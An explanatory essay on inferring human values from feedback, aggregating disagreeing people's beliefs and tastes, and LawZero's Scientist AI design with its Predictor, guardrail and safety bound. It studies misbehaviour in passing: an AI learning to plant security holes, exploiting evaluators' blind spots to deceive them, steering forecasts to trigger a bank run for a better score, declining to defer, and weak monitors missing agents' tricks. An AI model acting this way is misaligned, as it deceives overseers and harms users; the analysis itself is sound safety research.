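| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. Scariness must then be worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. If only these four features matter, four ratings are enough to predict what the child will think of any other story.

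Suppose a programmer rates code, and her other ratings show that she values working code at 5. She gives a 5 to a program that works but has a security hole she didn't notice. If an AI assumes she was rating the program as it actually is, it concludes that the hole is worth 0, so holes are harmless. If the AI instead models her beliefs correctly, it accounts for her not noticing the hole and concludes that the rating contains no information about holes. This is better, but her feedback still fits any value for security holes, including a large positive one, so the AI could learn to put them in.

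Lang and Forré show that another program can remove the ambiguity if she spots the hole in it. Suppose she rates that program −3. The AI can then infer that a hole is worth −8 to her, which is consistent with her earlier rating of 5. Without the belief model, the AI sees two programs with the same features but ratings of 5 and −3. Its best estimate is a compromise that values a hole at −4, half as bad as she thinks it is.

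In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator perceived can produce the real features of everything the AI might do. This condition fails if every program she evaluated looked free of holes, because no combination of those perceived features can produce a program with a hole. Knowing something about her values in advance can also resolve the ambiguity. For example, if the AI knows that children always dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness, it doesn't need the child's rating of story 3.

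Nobody has a complete list of the features a real evaluator uses, or of what she overlooks. Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. The proposal also depends on someone knowing what the evaluator missed. If only the AI knows, people have to trust it to report the gaps in its own oversight, and an AI that can predict what evaluators overlook could use that knowledge to deceive them.

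### Same tastes, different credences

In an assistance game, the AI has to learn the utility function it serves. The game becomes harder if the AI and the person disagree about the facts, even when they want exactly the same things.

Suppose a traveller has to catch a flight. Getting there by train is worth 10 to her, getting there by taxi is worth 6 because it costs more, and missing the flight is worth 0. There is talk of a rail strike. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the trains will run, and her assistant thinks there is a 20% chance. The expected value of taking the train is 9 by her credences and 2 by the assistant's, so she chooses the train and the assistant would have chosen the taxi.

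If the assistant wrongly assumes that she shares its credence, it will misread her tastes. If she thought the train was worth 2 and still preferred it, she would have to value the taxi at less than 2. The assistant may therefore conclude that she hates taxis, and on a later trip put her on a slow bus worth only 4 to her instead of in a taxi.

If the assistant knows the traveller's tastes and her credence, it has a reason not to let her decide. In the off-switch game, a robot gained by deferring to a person who knew whether the action was good for her. This traveller knows her own tastes perfectly, but by the assistant's credences, deferring yields 2 and booking the taxi yields 6. Her disagreement about the strike weakens the assistant's reason to defer, just as a tendency to make mistakes would.

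An assistant can avoid separating beliefs from tastes by learning the value of each act directly, as the robot of Benavoli and colleagues does. A robot that learned this way would book the train. It would respect her choice, but the values it learned would include her opinion about the strike, and it would keep acting on that opinion after the trains had stopped.

Communication also becomes harder. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, the standard game assumes that both players know the AI's prior over the person's goals, so each can work out what the AI learns from every move, and the person can choose her moves accordingly. In the earlier hotel example, Alice's first choice raised the assistant's credence that she cared most about quiet from 0.3 to 0.63. If she had thought the credence started at 0.5, she would have expected it to reach 0.8, and might have stopped correcting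 the assistant too early.

The traveller and her assistant should first share their evidence. The assistant may have seen a strike notice, or she may have a friend who drives the train. If they disagreed only because one of them knew more, the disagreement should then shrink. It can persist if they started from different priors or if she doesn't trust the assistant, and then the booking has to be based on someone's credence.

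### Two people who both want a duel

An AI that serves several people also has to deal with disagreements among them. One rule that might seem safe is what economists call the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, test the principle with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, not duelling at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to duel, since each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. But one will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they don't duel.

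Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The gentlemen have opposite values and contradictory beliefs, which happen to lead them to the same preference. He gives the example of a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest treasure that way of life and think the bridge will hardly affect it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives an outside funder no reason to pay for it, because only people's reasons for wanting it could justify the project, and those reasons contradict each other.

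Gilboa and colleagues would apply the principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They prove that a group following this restricted principle must have credences that are a weighted sum of its members' credences, and a utility function that is a weighted sum of their utility functions. With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning, values either death at −2, and rejects the duel.

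*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a narrower repair, based on the idea that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. A unanimous preference counts only if everyone could hold the same belief and still have that preference. The first gentleman needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6, and the second needs it to be below 1/6. No belief satisfies both, so their agreement doesn't count. An ordinary trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers pears does count.

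Averaging people's credences can miss what those credences reveal when taken together, as Mongin shows with an urn. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then gives a probability that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. A person who drew white says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

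This also affects the rule for agreed probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the rule can commit a group to a preference that every member would give up after they shared their private information. An AI that advises a group should therefore ask people for their evidence as well as their probabilities.

### Why two people can't meet in the middle

Suppose two people have shared their evidence and still disagree about both facts and values. In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved that an AI cannot act for them as a single agent with credences and utilities between theirs and also respect the preferences they share.

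Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) restate the theorem in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*. Two people who maximise expected utility have different credences and different utility functions, but they rank at least one pair of prizes in the same order. The only combinations of credences and a utility function that agree with them whenever both strictly prefer one act to another are the first person's and the second person's. The AI can copy one of them, but any compromise will sometimes reject an act that both prefer, as the average of the two gentlemen rejects the duel.

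Some algebra shows why. Call the two people's credences p₁ and p₂, and their utility functions U₁ and U₂. To respect their shared preferences, the AI has to rank acts by a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂. A prize x in state s then contributes

w₁ × p₁(s) × U₁(x) + w₂ × p₂(s) × U₂(x).

This sum mostly follows each person's values in the states that person thinks likely. A standard single agent has the same utility function in every state, but the sum has that form only if the two people have the same credences or the same values, or if one of the weights is zero.

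The economist John Harsanyi had reached a much more hopeful result in 1955 for people who share their beliefs. If p₁ and p₂ are the same function p, the sum becomes

p(s) × [w₁ × U₁(x) + w₂ × U₂(x)].

When people and the AI share credences, a compromise between them acts like an ordinary agent with those credences and a weighted sum of the two utility functions. Any positive weights will do, so there is a range of compromises to negotiate over. If they disagree about the facts, only the two ends of that range remain, which are the people's own preferences and the AI's. Letting the AI's utilities depend on the state helps only a little. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive if those utilities can be identified.

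### More weight for the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers an AI with two owners who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He asks which policies have no alternative that both owners would consider better, each judging by their own beliefs. He doesn't require the AI to have one set of credences for both.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

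If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But no robot with fixed weights can follow it. Such a robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and always gives her all of it if her weight is higher.

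When the robot sees the cake, it has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what it saw. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's interests then count nine times as much as Bob's. The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each person's interests count instead of how likely a hypothesis is. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

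The shift can be extreme over many observations. Suppose Alice gives each day's events a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives them 0.4. After ten days, her interests count about 58 times as much as his. Bob accepted this policy because he expected to be the better predictor. Critch and Russell acknowledge that it works only if the owners remain willing to uphold the agreement after its implicit bets are settled.

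The cake policy is also a case of spurious unanimity. The two utilities add up to 30 whatever the colour, but would add up to 40 if the robot split the cake. Alice prefers the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. No single probability satisfies both, so the policy fails the no-betting test, as the duel does.

Critch recommends such policies because people have to agree to share an AI. Two countries that can't agree on a joint system may race to build separate ones and neglect safety. They would more readily agree to a policy that looks good to each by its own beliefs, even if an outsider can see that they are betting against each other. This is a good argument that rivals might accept such a policy, but a weak argument that it would be best for them. An AI that maximized only Alice's and Bob's total welfare would split the cake, and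 each of them would expect to get 7 units less than from the bet.

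## Can an AI supply the probabilities and leave the values to people?

The maxim that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities assumes that the doctor can state a probability without adding her own values. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can do this.

### Drugs and belt buckles

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We need to be much surer that the drug is safe than that the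 buckles are sound.

Like the hospital's threshold for admitting patients, the cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is compared with the other, which no laboratory result can determine. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, its probability has to be above 99.9% to justify accepting it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires values, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the stricter standard to both would make the vet throw away vaccine that is good enough for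 monkeys. If the scientist instead tells them the probability, each can decide by their own values.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He wrote that settling on a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires values. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his own view, and admitted that the difficulties "may be fatal" to it.

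### Does choosing a number require values?

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks Jeffrey's reply leads to an endless regress, in which scientists assign a probability to a hypothesis, then a probability to that probability, and so on. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that this regress is unlikely to arise. That seems right, because someone can be 70% confident of rain without first forming an opinion about how confident she is.

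Douglas has a better argument about the work that comes before the final number. To find out whether dioxins cause liver cancer, pathologists examine tissue from rats, and some samples are borderline. Counting every borderline sample as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous and favours strict regulation, while counting none favours the industry. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* points out that scientists can report a range. If 20 of 100 rats clearly have cancer and another 10 are borderline, the range is 20% to 30%. This keeps the pathologists' values out of the result, but whoever uses it must decide what to do with a range, as with a credal set.

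In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) doubts that experts can separate their values from their credences in practice. He imagines asking an expert on trucks whether there is time to cross the road. The expert's "yes" combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how bad being hit would be, and the expert may not know how much each contributed. People also can't give the expert a list of their own values to use instead, because values depend on too many details. For example, a broken belt buckle is embarrassing in a classroom but could be deadly on a mountain.

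Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that the risk of error doesn't force a perfect scientist in an idealized Bayesian setting to make value judgements. But Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that real science advisers must make them for practical reasons. For example, an adviser with a credence of 64% who can report only "likely" or "uncertain" has to consider which word would do more damage if it misled people.

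A machine might come closer to Jeffrey's ideal than a person does, because engineers can settle how it calculates probabilities before anyone knows which decisions will depend on them.

### From claims to probabilities

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build such a machine, which it calls the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. Bengio and his colleagues worry that today's language models pick up unintended goals because they learn to imitate people and then to give answers people approve of. The Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

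The first step is to prepare the training data with software that records most text as a claim with its source and date, for example "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". The software records only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computer programs as facts. A thousand web pages calling the Earth flat would then teach the system about the people who wrote them, without making it treat their claim as true.

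Claims are still evidence, and their strength depends on the source. For example, a drug might have a 50% chance of working, and its manufacturer might announce success every time the drug worked and 80% of the time when it didn't. The manufacturer's announcement would then raise the probability that the drug works only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The same announcement from a laboratory that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the drug works, would raise the probability to 90%.

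A neural network called the Predictor then learns to answer questions of the form "How probable is y, given x?" Its target is the Bayesian posterior, calculated from the data and a broad prior, such as one that favours short explanations. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers are estimates of this posterior and are not influenced by the effects they might have.

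Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Whenever a source claims x, these statements must include "x is true", so the Predictor has to give a probability to the claim itself, not only to the source having made it.

For the drug, the Explainer might generate the statement "the researchers assigned patients to the drug at random". Suppose the Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 70%, and gives the drug a 90% chance of working if the statement is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The combined probability that the drug works is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. A real system would average over several sets of statements and could show them to the user. Some current models give inconsistent answers to linked questions like these, and the new training objective would penalise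 that inconsistency.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the event it is about. Imagine a bank whose customers trust an AI's forecasts. If the AI announces a probability of failure below 20%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the AI announces 20% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99%. Either 10% or 99% would be an accurate forecast once the AI had announced it.

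If developers reward the AI for accurate forecasts, it has a reason to cause the panic, even if nobody gives it the goal of ruining a bank. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it announces 10%, but only about 0.01 if it announces 99%.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers to reward a Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects its answers would have. Developers must train it on a fixed set of past data. If the bank fails, they can add the failure to the data for a later model, but they may not use it to score the current one. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

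They also express this rule as a mathematical symmetry. Roughly, if swapping some possible futures leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat the swapped futures alike. In one example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't do this, because any pull towards 5 requires an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The design imposes the symmetry only on training, so a partly trained Predictor may break it by making lopsided errors.

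To forecast whether the bank will fail, a surrounding program called the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of failure if the system announced 10%, and again for the probability if it announced 99%. Each query has a single right answer. When several announcements would prove accurate, the scaffold selects one by a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. Sometimes no announcement would be accurate, for example if a forecast of a crowded beach keeps everyone away and a forecast of an empty one attracts a crowd. The scaffold can then announce the number that comes closest to being accurate, or announce nothing.

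Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that getting accurate answers to such what-if questions remains an open problem. The bank example also shows a limit to Jeffrey's proposal, because a forecaster can't leave the decision entirely to others when publishing a number helps determine what happens.

### The guardrail

People define a harmful event in advance. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how probable that event would be if the system released the answer and if it withheld it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the event by at least a set amount.

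Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system answers and 0.01% if it doesn't. The log-odds are

ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −6.9 and ln(0.0001 / 0.9999) ≈ −9.2.

The difference is about 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if the threshold is 1 and releases it if the threshold is 3.

Measuring risk in log-odds is a value judgement. An answer that raises the risk from 5% to 10% increases the log-odds by only about 0.75, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would release it. Yet it adds 5 percentage points of risk, more than 50 times as much as the answer the guardrail withheld. If the harm is equally bad in both cases, the released answer's added risk lowers expected utility far more. Log-odds make sense for rare catastrophes, where a tenfold increase is a warning sign, but are poorly suited to common harms.

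Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each add 0.5 would each pass a threshold of 1, but together they could add 5, which would raise a risk of 0.01% to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total risk from all the answers the system releases. They leave the designers of a real system to work out how the two limits relate, for example by giving each answer a share of a fixed risk budget. They also assume that silence is the cautious option, which isn't true if a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

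The Predictor assigns probabilities, which Jeffrey said was the scientist's job. The guardrail accepts or rejects answers, which Rudner said scientists can't avoid doing, so someone has to tell it how bad a mistake would be. A single threshold for all users would bring back the problem in Jeffrey's vaccine example, where a vaccine meant for children needs a stricter threshold than one meant for monkeys, so people would need to set different thresholds for different uses.

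### The safety bound

Training could still produce, by accident, a Predictor that underestimates harm so often that the guardrail lets dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of harm above the total limit, compared with never answering. They prove that the probability of training producing one is at most the product of two numbers:

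- The largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error.
- The largest factor by which training can increase that share.

If the share were one in a billion and the factor were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect the factor to be modest because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

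The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on these two numbers, and nobody can calculate either. Engineers can't estimate the share by drawing networks at random, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes may well have a common cause. A single false belief, such as that people who joke about suicide are never at risk, could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues accept in their appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors coincide with ways a network can easily vary without changing its training error.

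Researchers could test the claim by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. The search could refute the claim by finding many, but it couldn't prove it.

The bound covers only harmful tendencies that arise within the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, malicious prompts, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the truth, so if the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor might let it through. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words, which questions in ordinary language wouldn't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

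### Who decides what counts as harm?

In a spring 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that society should decide the guardrail's threshold. In their paper, Bengio and colleagues also leave the definition of harm to people. They concede that a definition able to withstand an AI optimising against it would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but they think an imperfect definition will do because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

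People could write the definition in ordinary language, and the Predictor would spread its credence over the possible meanings. For example, if "serious psychological harm" is read narrowly, an answer might leave the risk at 0.01%, the same as staying silent, but if it is read broadly, the answer might raise the risk to 1%. If the Predictor gives each reading a credence of 50%, the overall risk is about 0.5%. The log-odds are then 3.9 higher than for staying silent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 3 withholds the answer.

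Ambiguity therefore makes the system more cautious, as Bengio and colleagues intend. But if the Predictor gives the broad reading a credence of only 5%, the rise is about 1.8 and the guardrail releases the answer. The Predictor's judgement about what people mean by "harm" then helps decide what counts as harm. People can reduce its influence by writing a more precise definition, but they can't anticipate every case.

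The design doesn't assume that moral claims can be true or that they can't. The system can record that someone said torture is wrong, because everyone can agree that the person said it. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth, and limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false.

Values also affect which questions the Predictor answers well. The design requires questions about harm to have a minimum weight in training. Since a network of limited size can't be equally accurate about everything, this choice influences where it makes errors. A Predictor trained mainly on questions about lethal doses might be poor at predicting addiction. Rudner's judgement about how serious an error would be is then made during training, before anyone asks a question.

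The choice of explanations also affects the probability. If the Explainer leaves out whether researchers assigned patients to the drug at random, the Predictor might output 90% instead of 75%. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates ideas doesn't need to be neutral, because a neutral one evaluates them. Neutral evaluation protects well against misleading arguments but less well against important omissions.

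### Can anyone build it?

The exact posterior can't be calculated in practice, and the results about accuracy hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. Bengio and colleagues reply that a real system can leave a margin for error and refuse to answer when it is too uncertain. If each estimate of the log-odds of harm could be off by 0.5, the difference between two estimates could be off by 1. A designer who wants to allow the log-odds to increase by at most 3 should therefore set the threshold at 2. But this works only if the designer knows how large the errors can be.

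An earlier version of the idea shows why that is hard. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed rejecting any action if even one plausible hypothesis predicted that it would cause major harm, much like the worst-case rule for credal sets. He thought the most serious danger was that the AI would miss a plausible hypothesis. A network rarely proposes explanations to which it assigns almost no probability, so its errors about them may go undetected. He suggested making sure the AI considers every theory in the scientific literature, which would help with known hazards but not with those nobody has thought of.

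Even if the Scientist AI works, companies may prefer systems that act. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search for information and use tools while the Predictor only predicts. They expect the Predictor to use the same network designs and raw data as today's language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor's structured reasoning might even make it more capable than those models.

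In the same interview, he agreed that companies would need roughly twice the computing power if they trained an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor each of their agents. He thought a specialised guardrail could manage with less, but a monitor weaker than the agent might miss its tricks. The mathematical guarantees also require training from scratch. Companies could adopt a retrained existing model soonest and at lower cost, but the guarantees wouldn't cover it.

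His longer-term plan is to build an agent by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. The published bound doesn't cover that agent either.

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists what the software that labels claims and facts must do, but gives no finished method. In the spring interview, Bengio said that even a rough prototype was still only planned. LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch. It also plans to retrain existing models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability.

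The paper also proposes checking whether a model distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x" when researchers reword or translate the claims. If a model's credence that the Earth is flat followed the number of web pages saying so, the first step of the design would have failed.
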